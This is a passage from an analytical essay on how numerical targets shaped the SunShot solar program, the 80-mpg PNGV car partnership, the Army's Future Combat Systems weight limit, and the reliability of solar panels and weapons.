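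If the deadline had gradually displaced riskier work, the exploratory share of funding should have fallen as 2020 approached. New materials received 43 percent of the combined money for the two kinds of research call in 2011, and 48 percent in the next round of each, in 2013 and 2014. That is at least mildly reassuring, but there were only two rounds. The national laboratories' $95 million was also larger than all four calls combined, and it could have shifted toward or away from riskier work.

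SunShot also avoided some of the deadline problem by setting another target before it had met the original one. By November 2016 the industry was about 90 percent of the way to 6 cents, and the program was already working toward 3 cents by 2030, according to the US Department of Energy. Project B looks much better to a manager whose next deadline is ten years later, since its 4-cent saving may now count. In February 2018 Tinker, who managed the photovoltaics program, said it funded research with a horizon of 10 to 15 years. The department had declared the 2020 goal met by then, so his description is weak evidence of how officials behaved under pressure.

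Some commentators thought the country was relying too much on small improvements. In 2012 Jigar Shah, the founder of the solar company SunEdison, argued that financial reforms and incremental innovation could bring solar below $2 per watt by 2020. *Getting to Cost-Competitive Solar Energy*, from the think tank ITIF, replied that this would take solar only about halfway to competing without subsidies, and that the rest would require more significant innovation in cells, manufacturing and storage. ITIF was criticizing Shah's view of energy policy rather than SunShot's budget, but the same reasoning would favor spending a larger share of that budget on new technology.

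### The forecast that silicon would fall short

In September 2013 the analyst firm Lux Research predicted that no solar technology would reach $1 per watt by 2020. Installed prices were then two to four times SunShot's targets. Lux expected a utility-scale plant to still cost $1.13 per watt in 2030, 13 percent more than the target, as the trade news site optics.org reported in *Analyst* (2013).

Lux expected advanced silicon to remain cheaper per watt than newer materials. It considered two-sided silicon panels the most promising technology, ahead of cells that stack several materials. Organic cells, one of the newer technologies SunShot was funding, seemed further from the target. Lux was right about which technology would lead but much too pessimistic about how much it would improve.

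The department declared the utility-scale goal met four years after the forecast, based on its figure of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and silicon panels accounted for most of the progress. In early 2018 First Solar, which makes cadmium telluride panels, was the only thin-film company among the world's ten largest panel makers. The department had also underestimated what ordinary improvements could do. In its 2014 portfolio, it wrote that the final 40 percent of the cost reduction would require "the most game-changing ideas", a phrase it applied to financing and manufacturing as well as new technology. The industry achieved that reduction three years later, mostly with better and cheaper versions of existing panels.

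So incremental work may well have been the right choice for that goal. There were enough projects like A to close the gap, and a manager who had funded only pyrite and organic cells would probably have missed the target.

It doesn't follow that SunShot should have funded the incremental work. According to the optics.org report, solar prices had fallen by 2013 more because of a huge oversupply of panels than because of new technology. The department's slides show that the spot price of silicon panels fell from $1.68 to $1.03 per watt between late 2010 and late 2011, far too soon for research SunShot began funding in 2011 to have had much effect. Manufacturers, many of them in China, had strong commercial reasons to keep cutting costs whether or not the United States had a target.

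If industry will carry out Project A anyway, public money for A gains nothing, while money for B gains 0.2 cents, so B is better even for a manager who cares only about the deadline. The department's criteria for new funding programs included whether the money would make a significant difference beyond what the private sector and other funders were already doing. A program that applied this criterion strictly could have a numerical target and still leave most of the incremental work to companies.

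Meeting the target also reveals little about how cheap solar power might have become with a more exploratory portfolio, because exploratory research can take so long to produce benefits. First Solar and its predecessor began working with the government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory in 1990. Their joint method for depositing thin films won a research award in 2003, three years after a ten-year target set in 1990 would have expired.

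## What happens when one performance number selects the technology?

Any kind of solar panel could count toward SunShot's cost target, so officials could fund several materials at once. Some performance targets leave far less choice. If only one technology looks able to reach the number by the deadline, whoever set the number has more or less picked the technology, possibly without meaning to. This happened in two American programs, one to produce a family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel and the other to produce an army brigade that could reach any place on Earth in four days.

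### The 80-mile-per-gallon sedan

On September 29, 1993, President Clinton launched the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles, a joint research program between the federal government and Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. Its most specific goal was a family sedan with up to three times the fuel economy of comparable 1994 models, or about 80 miles per gallon (mpg). The partners planned to have production prototypes by 2004. The car also had to cost no more to own than a 1994 sedan and be just as roomy and useful. The program also aimed to improve American car manufacturing and to put its inventions into ordinary vehicles as soon as they were ready, but it set no numerical target for either goal.

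The conditions on cost and size mattered because gasoline was cheap and American buyers had little reason to pay for fuel economy. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and regularly reviewed the partnership, explained in 2001 that the target was meant to produce a car buyers would have no reason to reject, because it would have everything they wanted and triple the mileage. That argument fails if the car costs thousands of dollars more.

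The deadline strongly influenced the choice of engine. At the end of 1997 the partners dropped gas turbines, Stirling engines and flywheels as leading candidates, in some cases because ten years was too short to develop them. They kept fuel cells as a longer-term prospect. For the 2004 car they chose a direct-injection diesel engine because it seemed most likely to meet the fuel economy target in time. The council's reviewers agreed with these choices.

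In early 2000, the companies showed three concept cars, the Ford Prodigy, the General Motors Precept and the DaimlerChrysler ESX3. All three were diesel hybrids that achieved between 70 and 80 mpg. In each, an electric drive assisted a small diesel engine that shut off when the car stopped. To reach that fuel economy, the companies had also cut the cars' weight by 20 to 31 percent with lighter materials and new ways of building the body.

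By then the diesel engine was in trouble. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency, one of the program's federal partners, had issued Tier 2 emission standards that limited nitrogen oxides and soot much more strictly than the rules in force when the program began. Engineers were working on devices to clean the exhaust, but these added cost and used extra fuel, with estimates ranging from 0.5 to 8 percent. The devices also needed diesel fuel with very little sulfur, which refiners did not have to supply until June 2006, two years after the program's deadline.

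Switching to a gasoline engine would have made the emission standards easier to meet. But the National Research Council estimated that it could have lowered fuel economy by as much as 25 percent, from 80 mpg to 60. So the program moved a large part of its resources into reducing the diesel engine's emissions.

Only the diesel hybrid had much chance of reaching 80 mpg by 2004, so the target left the partners with no margin when the government tightened the emission rules, although it didn't cause the tightening. The partners had some warning, since the National Research Council's 1999 review had asked the agencies to study how future emission limits would affect the choice of engine. A year later, in the council's *PNGV's Response to the Fifth Report* (2000), the reviewers were still not convinced that anyone had done this adequately.

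Cost was an even bigger problem. According to the same 2000 review, the projected cost of every candidate vehicle far exceeded the program's objective. The National Research Council expected a car close to 80 mpg to sell for several thousand dollars more than a conventional competitor. Nearly everything that saved fuel was expensive, including the light materials, diesel engine, batteries and electronics. Batteries in the hybrids that Japanese companies were already selling cost at least five times the partnership's target.

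The partners had cost targets for the major components, but the reviewers could not tell whether a car whose components all met those targets would be affordable. This was partly because the companies treated their cost estimates for whole vehicles as proprietary and discussed them with the reviewers only in closed sessions. Each company could show the public a car with impressive mileage, but it had only confidential projections of what the car would cost.

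In 2001, the National Research Council found that most of the requirements for the 2004 car, such as performance, comfort and safety, looked achievable, but that the combination of 80 mpg and affordability "appears out of reach". The reviewers thought that no reasonable amount of funding would guarantee it, and that this had been clear for some time. In their view, the program lacked breakthrough ideas and talented people more than money. They also advised against building the production prototypes, because spending so much on a car that nobody could market would be wasteful.

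### Why miles per gallon was a poor metric

The country wanted to burn less oil, but miles per gallon is a misleading measure of fuel savings. A vehicle's annual fuel use is the distance it travels that year divided by its mpg, so each additional mile per gallon saves less fuel than the one before. At 14,000 miles a year, going from 15 to 16 mpg saves 58 gallons, while going from 79 to 80 saves about 2.

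The table compares some larger improvements at the same annual mileage. The sedan starts from 26.7 mpg, which is a third of 80.

| Vehicle | Change in mpg | Gallons a year before | Gallons a year after | Gallons saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 15 to 24 | 933 | 583 | 350 |
| Sedan | 26.7 to 60 | 525 | 233 | 292 |
| Sedan | 26.7 to 70 | 525 | 200 | 325 |
| Sedan | 26.7 to 80 | 525 | 175 | 350 |

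A truck that gets 24 mpg saves as much fuel as the sedan that three of the world's largest carmakers could not make affordable. Pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles had also grown to 46 percent of new light-vehicle sales, and the average fuel economy of new light vehicles had fallen from 25.9 mpg in 1987 to 24 in 2000. The National Research Council's *Program Overview*, a chapter of the 2001 review, uses a smaller improvement to show that trucks offer larger fuel savings. Raising a 15-mpg truck's mileage by 20 percent saves about 155 gallons a year, while the same percentage increase for a 28-mpg sedan saves 83.

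The metric also made giving up the diesel look worse than it was. A 60-mpg gasoline hybrid would have delivered five-sixths of the fuel savings, even though it would have missed the target by a quarter. The diesel would have saved only 58 more gallons a year, or about $117 if fuel costs $2 a gallon. It's hard to believe that this was worth a large part of the program's resources, and if the target had been in gallons, someone would at least have asked whether it was.

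Switching from miles per gallon to gallons per 100 miles would not have been enough by itself, because for a single sedan, 80 mpg and 1.25 gallons per 100 miles are the same target, and both metrics rank competing designs in the same order. Measuring in gallons helps only if the program can count a near miss as a partial success or move its effort to another kind of vehicle, and the partnership's numerical goal allowed neither.

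The National Research Council therefore recommended basing the target on total fuel savings, preferably across all new cars and light trucks, and translating the result into mpg for the public. It also warned that choosing just one type of vehicle "can also result in a narrower search for new technology". The proposed metric has a weakness, because total fuel use depends on how many vehicles people buy, which no laboratory controls. But it would have directed researchers to the vehicles where a given improvement saved the most fuel.

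The reviewers thought the 80-mpg goal was unreachable, but they credited it with giving the program focus and a set of "challenging but realistic research targets". Joint teams of government and industry researchers had examined a wide range of technologies and produced the knowledge behind three working concept cars in six years. The three carmakers had invested many hundreds of millions of dollars, and all had announced hybrid trucks or sport utility vehicles for 2003 and 2004, with gasoline engines and fuel economy 10 to 30 percent better than comparable models.

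It is unclear how much of this resulted from the target. Toyota and Honda, which were outside the partnership, were already selling hybrids, the Prius and the Insight, though these were much smaller than the cars planned under the program. The National Research Council believed that the American goal had stimulated development worldwide, but the American companies might have built hybrids without the target once their competitors had.

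### A brigade anywhere in 96 hours

Future Combat Systems was the largest acquisition program the US Army had ever planned. The Army wanted to equip whole brigades with new armored vehicles, drones, robots and sensors, all connected by a wireless network. After the program failed, the Army asked RAND, a nonprofit research institution, to find out why. RAND's *Lessons from the Army’s Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) draws on interviews with former officials and on successive versions of the Army's requirements.

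General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, set out the vision in a speech in October 1999. The war in Kosovo had ended that June without the Army sending any units into combat, and Army leaders feared their service was becoming irrelevant. Shinseki said the Army should be able to put a combat-ready brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, a division within 120 hours and five divisions within 30 days. RAND found no evidence that any study had recommended 96 hours. Several former officials recalled that nobody had validated the figure before the speech or soon after it.

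The time limit for moving a brigade restricted the weight of its vehicles because of the aircraft needed to carry them. The Army's heavy vehicles would have to travel on large C-17 and C-5 transports, which need long runways and parking space that many countries lack. RAND had calculated in 2001 that these transports alone could not meet the Army's deployment goals. The plan therefore also needed the C-130, a smaller aircraft that can land on rough strips. A C-130 can carry roughly 20 tons, so the new vehicles had to weigh less than that, even though they were supposed to match the firepower and protection of the M1 Abrams tank, which weighs more than 60 tons.

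The weight limit had sources besides the 96-hour goal. Army planning documents had specified vehicles of 15 or 16 tons as early as 1997, two years before Shinseki's speech. Planners also wanted to fly vehicles within a war zone and land them behind the enemy. They imagined doing this with a huge vertical-takeoff aircraft that did not exist, and used the C-130 as a stand-in. The Army removed the new aircraft from its long-term spending plan in 2002, but the weight limit based on the C-130 stayed. Shinseki's goal made an existing preference for light vehicles urgent and gave it the authority of the Army's most senior officer.

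In January 2000, about three months after the speech, the Army's program manager told industry that fitting in a C-130 was the only requirement contractors could not trade against something else. The formal request for proposals added a second, a combat-ready weight under 20 tons. Otherwise the four competing teams could start from what the Army called a "clean sheet of paper", and one team proposed three families of vehicles, weighing 16, 9 and 6 tons. At this stage the numbers probably encouraged invention more than they restricted it.

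### How the limit shaped the vehicles

Before the Army completed its written requirements, airlift experts warned it at least four times, by RAND's count, that the weight limit was too close to what a C-130 could carry. In June 2002 the Army's transport engineers calculated that a C-130 with reserve fuel and the extra armor normal for combat missions could carry no more than 34,000 pounds. In August they advised allowing for vehicles to grow 25 percent heavier over their lifetime, as earlier ones had. If a 38,000-pound vehicle grew by half that much, the aircraft could carry it only 30 nautical miles, even in ideal conditions. The lead contractor recommended a limit of either 13.7 or 15.2 tons, depending on where the aircraft could refuel.

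In April 2003 the Army set the weight limit at 19 tons (38,000 pounds). It had also run an experiment comparing ways to get C-130-sized vehicles from Washington State to Afghanistan. Sea transport was significantly faster than air, which suggested that sizing vehicles for the C-130 might be a mistake.

When the program entered full development in May 2003, none of the planned vehicles was light enough. Estimates the next month put the lightest at 21.5 tons stripped for flight and 23 tons ready for combat, and the heaviest at more than 29 tons. Over the next few years, the Army raised the allowance for a fully equipped vehicle to 24 tons, then 27.4 and then 30. Engineers called the weight growth a "death spiral" because more armor required a bigger engine and stronger suspension, which added more weight.

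The 19-ton limit for flight never officially changed, so the Army changed what it counted as a vehicle ready to fly. Its original plans allowed for three-quarters of a tank of fuel, a full fighting load of ammunition and everyone on board. Later versions reduced this to a quarter of a tank, enough ammunition for limited self-defense and no passengers. The armor that protected against heavy machine guns became an attachment for the crew to fit after landing. The time allowed to get a vehicle fully ready for combat grew from 30 minutes to between four and six hours. Crews would need help from their passengers, who would have to arrive on other aircraft.

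These changes undermined the reason for the limit. The Army had wanted light vehicles so that a brigade could land near an enemy and fight at once. A force that needs six hours to bolt on its armor has to land well away from the enemy, who can use the time to attack first. The Army dropped the 96-hour goal in 2005 but kept the C-130 requirement, which the goal had helped justify, until the program ended. In November 2007 the Army's training command recommended replacing the C-130 requirement, but the new requirements never got beyond a draft.

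Some officials defended the limit as a way to make engineers try harder. Lieutenant General Joseph Yakovac, who managed the program from 2001 to 2003, later called it a "stretch goal" and said the vehicle was never meant to fly in a C-130, at least in one piece. This defense has some merit, since a smaller vehicle burns less fuel and can cross more bridges, and a C-17 could carry up to three of them. But the Army had never made this reasoning part of its formal strategy, and some of the people writing requirements insisted for years that they needed to fly vehicles in C-130s. Engineers were therefore working toward a limit that some of their superiors considered essential and others considered only a way to motivate them.

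### Armor, information and roadside bombs

A 20-ton vehicle cannot carry a heavy tank's armor. The Army planned to make up for this with sensors and a fast network, which would let soldiers find an enemy first and destroy him from a distance, so that he could rarely fire at them. The vehicles' survival therefore depended on a network that did not exist yet.

The vehicles had a firm weight limit from the beginning, but the network had no comparable number. Of the 560 requirements the Pentagon approved in 2003, 170 had a goal but no minimum. About a third of those were in the category that mainly covered the network and what soldiers would learn from it. RAND concluded that by putting its most ambitious requirements on the vehicle, the Army had made the vehicle the main engineering challenge, although the network was the more fundamental one. The Army later reduced what it expected from the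 network's automatic analysis of sensor data. In 2007 the manager of an essential communications program said the program could not fully support the intelligence requirements until 2018.

Leaving the network's requirements open was defensible, since nobody understood the network well enough to set sensible minimums. A made-up number might have done as much harm to the network as it did to the vehicles. The mistake was committing to thin armor before knowing whether the network could make up for it.

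Then the wars changed, and insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan hid among civilians and killed American soldiers with roadside bombs, which even the best sensors could not reliably detect. The vehicle had a flat bottom 18 inches off the ground, and the Army's chief of staff told senators in 2009 that it was "clearly not survivable" in those conditions. In 2008, after the bombs had been killing soldiers in Iraq for over five years, he had ordered an add-on kit, weighing several tons, that gave the vehicle a V-shaped hull to deflect blasts.

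Defense News' retrospective *30 Years* attributes part of the failure to the lack of any mechanism for periodically re-examining the program's key assumptions. That is slightly too harsh, because the Army did revise its official threat assessment every two years. RAND found that later versions increasingly covered insurgents and bombs. But they did not present these as the most urgent threats, and the requirements changed little in response.

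On April 6, 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that he would cancel the vehicles. The whole program formally ended on June 23. The government had spent about $14 billion, and only some of the program's components continued in other projects.

### How much of the failure was the number's fault?

Gates's reasons for the cancellation included the design's central idea, that lower weight and better information could compensate for less armor, so the weight limit contributed fairly directly to the cancellation. The limit also wasted engineering effort, because designers had to keep reworking vehicles that everyone could see were too heavy.

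But a more sensible limit would probably not have saved the program. By the end, its engineers were designing 30-ton vehicles, and Gates cancelled them anyway. He also objected to the contract's fee structure and to the lack of any role for the bomb-resistant trucks the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion on. The program depended on new radios that other offices were developing to their own specifications. The Army had written its first roughly 550 requirements in about four months, too quickly to check whether most were technically possible. Congress cut the program's budget repeatedly, and in 2007 the Army dropped four of the 18 planned systems, a decision it called "strictly budget driven".

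The Army bought the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle, as a stopgap, partly because a light brigade could deploy quickly. The Stryker initially weighed about 16 tons, and General Dynamics based it on an existing Canadian vehicle. The first Stryker brigade went to Iraq in late 2003, about three years after the company won the contract, so the Army could get a light vehicle into service quickly when it used technology that already worked. Future Combat Systems depended on technology that had not been invented yet because, unlike the Stryker, it had to replace a 60-ton tank while staying within its weight limit.

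### What each target fixed too early

The car partnership committed to a sedan in 1993, before trucks had taken nearly half the market, and to a diesel engine in 1997, two years before the new emission rules. Both choices were defensible at the time. The Army's choice is harder to defend, because much of the information it lacked was available. It could have asked its transport engineers what a C-130 can carry before telling contractors that the aircraft was non-negotiable, and it could have tested a small version of the network before giving up the armor.

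The two numbers also differed in how closely they tracked their goals. Mpg has its faults, but raising a car's mpg always reduces the fuel it burns over a given distance. Making a vehicle lighter gets a brigade to a war sooner only if enough aircraft are available, the airfields are usable and the vehicle can fight when it arrives. This was a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because the Army could have cut every vehicle to 19 tons and still been unable to deploy a brigade in 96 hours.

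A near miss is worth more under some targets than others. A 70-mpg sedan would have saved 93 percent as much fuel as an 80-mpg one. A vehicle slightly too heavy for a C-130 can't be flown in one at all, though it may still be cheaper to fuel. RAND advised the Army to choose ambitious requirements that remain useful even if engineers only partly meet them.

The car target was also much easier to abandon than the Army's. The companies could put gasoline hybrids into trucks under the partnership's other goals, and an outside committee could say in public that 80 mpg was unrealistic. In the Army, the chief of staff had announced the 96-hour figure himself, and officials had then raised expectations in Congress. The contractor's engineers could propose changes to the requirements, but they typically waited 6 to 18 months for an answer. At one point the program had approved 17 of the vehicle team's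 147 proposals.

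## What happens to reliability and system integration when they are not measured?

Suppose a developer can build a solar plant for $1.00 per watt that will last 30 years, or use thinner materials and build one for $0.90 per watt that will last 20. On cost per watt, the second plant is 10 percent better. To compare what their electricity costs, the developer has to spread each construction bill over the life of the plant, as a bank does with a mortgage. The yearly payment on each dollar is

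r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)),

where r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. At 6 percent interest, this comes to 7.26 cents over 30 years and 8.72 cents over 20. If each watt of capacity produces 1.8 kilowatt-hours a year, the capital cost per kilowatt-hour is

$1.00 × 0.0726 / 1.8 = 4.0 cents for the first plant

$0.90 × 0.0872 / 1.8 = 4.4 cents for the second.

Cost per watt fell by 10 percent, and the electricity became 8 percent more expensive.

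A target in cents per kilowatt-hour should reveal this, but only if analysts know how long the plant will last. Nobody has watched a new design age for 30 years, so they assume a lifetime. If they assume 30 years for both plants, the cheaper one comes out at 3.6 cents and the program reports progress. Real estimates have the same weakness. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) estimates levelized cost from each plant's own construction cost and output, but uses industry averages for design life and panel degradation rates. Unusually fragile panels would not change a plant's estimate until the plant's output dropped.

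A cheaper plant with a shorter life can be a good buy. The last ten years of the 30-year plant supply a third of its electricity but only about a sixth of its present value, because income that far off is worth much less today at 6 percent interest. The $0.90 plant would be the better buy if it lasted 24 years, and at 10 percent interest its electricity would cost almost the same as the 30-year plant's even if it lasted only 20. But under this metric, the program gets credit for the saving whether or not it justifies the shorter life.

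SunShot's officials understood this trade-off. The U.S. Department of Energy's *On the Path to SunShot*, a midpoint review of the program, compared two extreme cases for a home system with very efficient panels. If the system lasted 50 years and its panels lost 0.2 percent of their output a year, it could meet the cost goal with panels priced at almost $1.20 per watt. If it lasted 10 years and they lost 2 percent a year, the panels would have to be free.

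Smaller defects can matter too. *Quality issues raise PV systems' LCOE more than 20%* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026), a trade press article, covers a report in which the solar inspection firm HelioVolta found that poor quality can raise the levelized cost of a solar plant by more than a fifth. An inspection firm has an interest in that conclusion, but the figure is at least plausible given the arithmetic above.

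### Thinner glass on bigger panels

Solar panels depend on glass to keep water out and insulate the electrical parts. Until about 2020, most had a 3.2-millimeter sheet of glass on the front and plastic on the back. Panels for large plants now usually have glass on both sides so they can also collect light from the back, but each sheet is only about 2 millimeters thick. The panels have also grown from about 2 square meters to about 3.

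pv magazine reported in 2026 that operators and testing labs have been finding cracked solar panels since about 2021, with no sign of hail, stones or any other impact. Silverman, Palmiotti and colleagues investigated such cases for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in *Tough Break* (2024). In their experience, the affected plants all use panels with two sheets of glass, each thinner than 3 millimeters.

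Part of the reason is that manufacturers strengthen glass with heat treatment, which compresses the surface and keeps small flaws from growing. The compressed layer is about a fifth of the glass's thickness, or 0.64 millimeters in the old glass and 0.4 in the new. A flaw half a millimeter deep would stay within this layer in the old glass but extend past it in the new glass, where it could spread even with no load on the panel.

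Silverman and colleagues, however, listed five contributing factors and found no single cause. The factors included rough edges, sheets pinched together during manufacture, and larger panels on frames that nobody had redesigned for them. Each factor either also occurred in unbroken panels or could not explain the breakage alone. The researchers mention cost pressure as a likely reason for careless edge finishing and flimsier mounting structures.

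*Growing Panes* (2025), a paper from the same laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories, examines the combined effect of these design changes. Engineers often describe a product's failure rate as a "bathtub curve" that starts high because of defects, stays low for many years, and rises again as the product wears out. The paper suggests that larger panels, thinner glass and weaker frames may together have brought back the early failures. It also finds that buyers either lack information about reliability or cannot prioritize it when choosing panels. As in the two-task model, manufacturers gain little from spending money on a quality that customers cannot see.

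Nobody has a good estimate of how common the cracks are. At a test site in Brazil, researchers found cracked glass on 83 of 158 large panels within eight months. A consultancy reported breakage of over 15 percent at a plant in the Asia-Pacific region. David Devir, an engineer at the testing and certification company VDE, collected these cases in *Understanding and preventing PV module glass fracture* (2025). He considers the Brazilian rate an outlier but says people at industry conferences often mention rates of 2, 5 or even 10 percent. On a 100-megawatt plant with 600-watt panels, 2 percent would mean replacing 3,333 panels.

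Panels do have to pass a certification test, but the international standard lets manufacturers declare the load a panel should withstand with a particular mounting. According to Devir, the declared load of a typical panel for large plants has fallen by more than 55 percent since 2015, while its area has grown by about 65 percent. The standard load tests also do not reproduce the cracks that operators see in the field. This looks like an extremal failure. Passing the test may have been a reasonable sign of durability for small panels with thick glass, but manufacturers now make panels well outside that range.

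### What the test labs found

Kiwa PVEL, a commercial laboratory, tests panels more harshly than certification requires, for example by heating and cooling them 600 times instead of 200. It reports results by manufacturer and by bill of materials (the particular set of components in a panel), because panels with the same model number can contain different parts. The 2025 and 2026 figures below come from Kiwa PVEL's *The 2026 PV Module Reliability Scorecard* (2026), and the 2024 figures come from PV Tech's *Module test failures continue to increase* (2026).

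| Report | Manufacturers with at least one failure | Bills of materials with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 66% | 41% |
| 2025 | 83% | 59% |
| 2026 | 87% | 61% |

The figure for bills of materials is more informative than the figure for manufacturers, which sounds worse than it is. If 61 percent of bills of materials fail at least one test, a manufacturer that submits two has about an 85 percent chance of at least one failure, assuming the results are independent. Each bill of materials also goes through many tests, so it has many chances to fail. Most of the rise in the figure for bills of materials came between 2024 and 2025.

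Kiwa PVEL also has a commercial interest in these results. It sells subscriptions to its detailed test reports, and buyers have more reason to subscribe if panels often fail. The sample changes from year to year. Of the 43 manufacturers on its 2026 list of top performers, 13 appeared for the first time, and some earlier ones had dropped out. Part of the increase could therefore come from inexperienced factories instead of weaker designs. *Navigating the quality challenges of US module procurement* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) describes variable quality in the American market as new suppliers compete to enter it.

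A second laboratory, RETC, reported "red flag" results for 11 percent of its damp heat tests (Casey, 2026, *Damp heat and UVID show highest 'red flag' rates*), while 32 percent of Kiwa PVEL's bills of materials had a failure in damp heat. Ultraviolet damage was among RETC's most frequent problems but was Kiwa PVEL's rarest, at 3 percent. The laboratories use different criteria and test different panels, so neither laboratory's percentages are reliable estimates for the whole market.

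Comparisons within one laboratory are more convincing because the tests are the same. In Kiwa PVEL's hail tests, 45-millimeter ice balls broke 61 percent of panels with two 2-millimeter sheets of glass but only 7 percent of panels with thicker glass. Under mechanical load, 6.9 percent of large panels with frames at least 35 millimeters high broke, compared with 17.9 percent of those with lower frames. The cheaper designs therefore seem weaker, regardless of the trend in the overall failure rate.

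On the same scorecard, qualities that customers pay for directly improved. Energy yields rose, and power loss fell in several tests. Every bill of materials that completed the mechanical tests lost less than 2 percent of its power, even though 26 percent of those tested had at least one broken panel. A buyer who looked only at power ratings would have seen steady improvement.

### Did SunShot cause the cracks?

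Devir links the broken glass to the race to cut costs and names SunShot. He notes that the industry met the program's goal early, and quotes the warning to be careful what you wish for. His explanation is reasonable, since thinner glass and lighter frames do lower the cost per watt.

But Devir himself says that global markets followed a similar trend, with the levelized cost of large solar plants falling 82 percent between 2010 and 2019. If an American target had been the main cause, costs should have fallen faster in the United States than elsewhere. The installed cost of large American plants fell 73 percent between 2010 and 2024, according to Seel and colleagues. Worldwide, installed costs fell 88 percent between 2010 and 2025, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026). Differences in wages,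 tariffs and methods make this comparison rough, but it doesn't suggest that costs fell faster in the United States.

The cracks have also appeared in many countries. Manufacturers were competing on price long before SunShot could have influenced their designs, and they are still doing so nine years after the Department of Energy declared the goal met. Chinese panel makers were still in poor financial health in November 2026, according to *PV Chart of the Week* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). The head of an Indian glass company told pv magazine that customers were entirely responsible for the shift to thinner glass.

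SunShot may have had some influence. Announcing a price per watt as the national goal encourages everyone to compare plants that way, and the program funded manufacturing research intended to make panels cheaper. But the glass is much better evidence about markets than about research targets. It shows that a price per watt rewards people for reducing safety margins, and private buyers were applying that reward without the Department of Energy's help.

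A public research program could have put durability ahead of cost. Durability was a natural subject for public money because companies had much more reason to make panels cheaper than to find out how they would fail. The department's solar office did fund the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's work on glass, but the study by Silverman and colleagues came out about three years after the unexplained cracks began to appear.

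### Weapons that met their other requirements

The reliability of solar panels suffered partly because buyers could not see it. Reliability has also suffered in US military systems, even though the military sets a numerical reliability requirement for each major system and tests whether the system meets it. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) collected several counts of the test results.

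| Period | Count | Share that met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–90 | Operational tests of the largest programs | 41% |
| 1996–2000 | Operational tests of the largest programs | 20% |
| 1997–2006 | Operational tests of the Army's largest systems | About a third |
| 2006–11 | 52 systems reported to Congress | 50% |

The first two rows show a clear decline, but the later trend is harder to judge because the later counts cover different systems. In a more favorable, broader count, the Pentagon's testing office reported that only 30 percent of 170 systems it had overseen since 1985 failed to demonstrate the required reliability.

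Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, told the council's panel that the problem became very serious in the mid-1990s. Reformers had eliminated sets of military standards, the Secretary of Defense's office had stopped overseeing quality and reliability, and program offices had lost many of their staff. Weapons have also become more complex and more dependent on software, which would have made the requirements harder to meet even without these changes.

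The National Research Council also found a problem with the Pentagon's priorities. The Pentagon distinguishes a system's effectiveness, which is whether it can do its job when everything works, from its suitability, which includes how often everything works. The council agreed that effectiveness should come first, because a reliable weapon is useless if it cannot do its job, but it thought the Pentagon had gone too far by assuming that engineers could fix reliability later. Officials on the F-22A fighter program decided to spend development money mainly on requirements other than reliability. After seven years of production, the Air Force had to budget an unplanned $400 million to fix quality problems and bring the aircraft up to its basic reliability requirements.

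Failing a reliability test had few consequences. Half of the 52 systems in the 2006–11 count missed their thresholds, and all 52 went into full production. In commercial markets, a manufacturer loses sales and pays warranty claims when its product breaks. The National Research Council explained that the government, by contrast, often commits to buying large quantities of a weapon before the defects are evident, so it bears most of the risk.

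Neglecting reliability can cost far more than it saves. For one model of Seahawk helicopter, an extra 2.4 hours of average running time before a failure would have saved an estimated $592 million over 20 years. The National Research Council warned that officials who do not connect reliability with lifetime cost may accept a slightly less reliable design to save a little on the purchase, and end up with a system that costs much more to operate. The $0.90 solar plant is a smaller example of the same problem. The Pentagon's early comparisons of possible systems did not have to consider how reliability affects lifetime cost, although many did.

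The council recommended making reliability a "key performance parameter", which would make it mandatory under the contract, and requiring senior approval to relax it. These programs buy weapons, and the decline coincided with the loss of standards and staff, so they don't isolate the effect of targets on research. But they show that adding a second metric may achieve little if managers can miss it and still proceed.

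### When the electricity arrives

A plant that never breaks may still produce much of its power when few people need it. Electricity is expensive to store, so its price changes from hour to hour. Levelized cost doesn't account for these differences, so a kilowatt-hour at noon on a sunny April day counts the same as one on a hot August evening.

The economist Paul Joskow criticized this in *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies* (2011). Levelized cost works well for comparing coal and nuclear plants that run around the clock, because their electricity is worth about the same. It is misleading for wind and solar plants, which run when the weather allows. In one of his examples, wind power at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour isn't cheap if it mostly arrives at night, when electricity sells for 2.5 cents. A gas turbine whose power costs 25 cents may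 still be worthwhile if it can run whenever the price is higher than that.

Joskow also pointed out that levelized cost tends to overvalue wind compared with solar. Solar plants generate during the day, when people use more electricity, so the metric could understate the value of the first ones in a region. But each additional plant adds supply in the same hours and lowers the price of electricity during them.

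Suppose electricity sells for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour during eight sunny hours and 4 cents during the other sixteen. A plant that runs constantly earns 4.7 cents on average, and a solar plant earns 6. After developers build many solar plants, the price in the sunny hours falls to 1 cent. The constant plant now earns 3 cents on average, and the solar plant earns 1. The solar plant's profit of 2 cents has become a loss of 3, even though its levelized cost has stayed at 4 cents.

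The value factor is the value of solar power divided by the value of a constant supply. In this example it falls from 129 percent to 33 percent. Seel and colleagues estimated the actual figures for 2024, the latest year in their data, from hourly wholesale prices and payments for being available at times of high demand. The table shows their estimates for three of the regions they studied.

| Region | Solar's share of electricity | Value of constant supply, per megawatt-hour | Value of solar, per megawatt-hour | Value factor |
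|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30% | $61 | $18 | 30% |
| Texas | 10% | $29 | $24 | 83% |
| Central Plains | 1% | $33 | $60 | 181% |

Nationally, solar power was worth $32 per megawatt-hour in 2024, or 80 percent as much as a constant supply of power. Power from the average new solar plant cost $60 per megawatt-hour before tax credits and $41 after them. The $60 cost equals SunShot's target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and inflation has made 6 cents worth less than it was in 2011. The average new plant therefore met the target, but its power was worth only about half of what it cost before tax credits.

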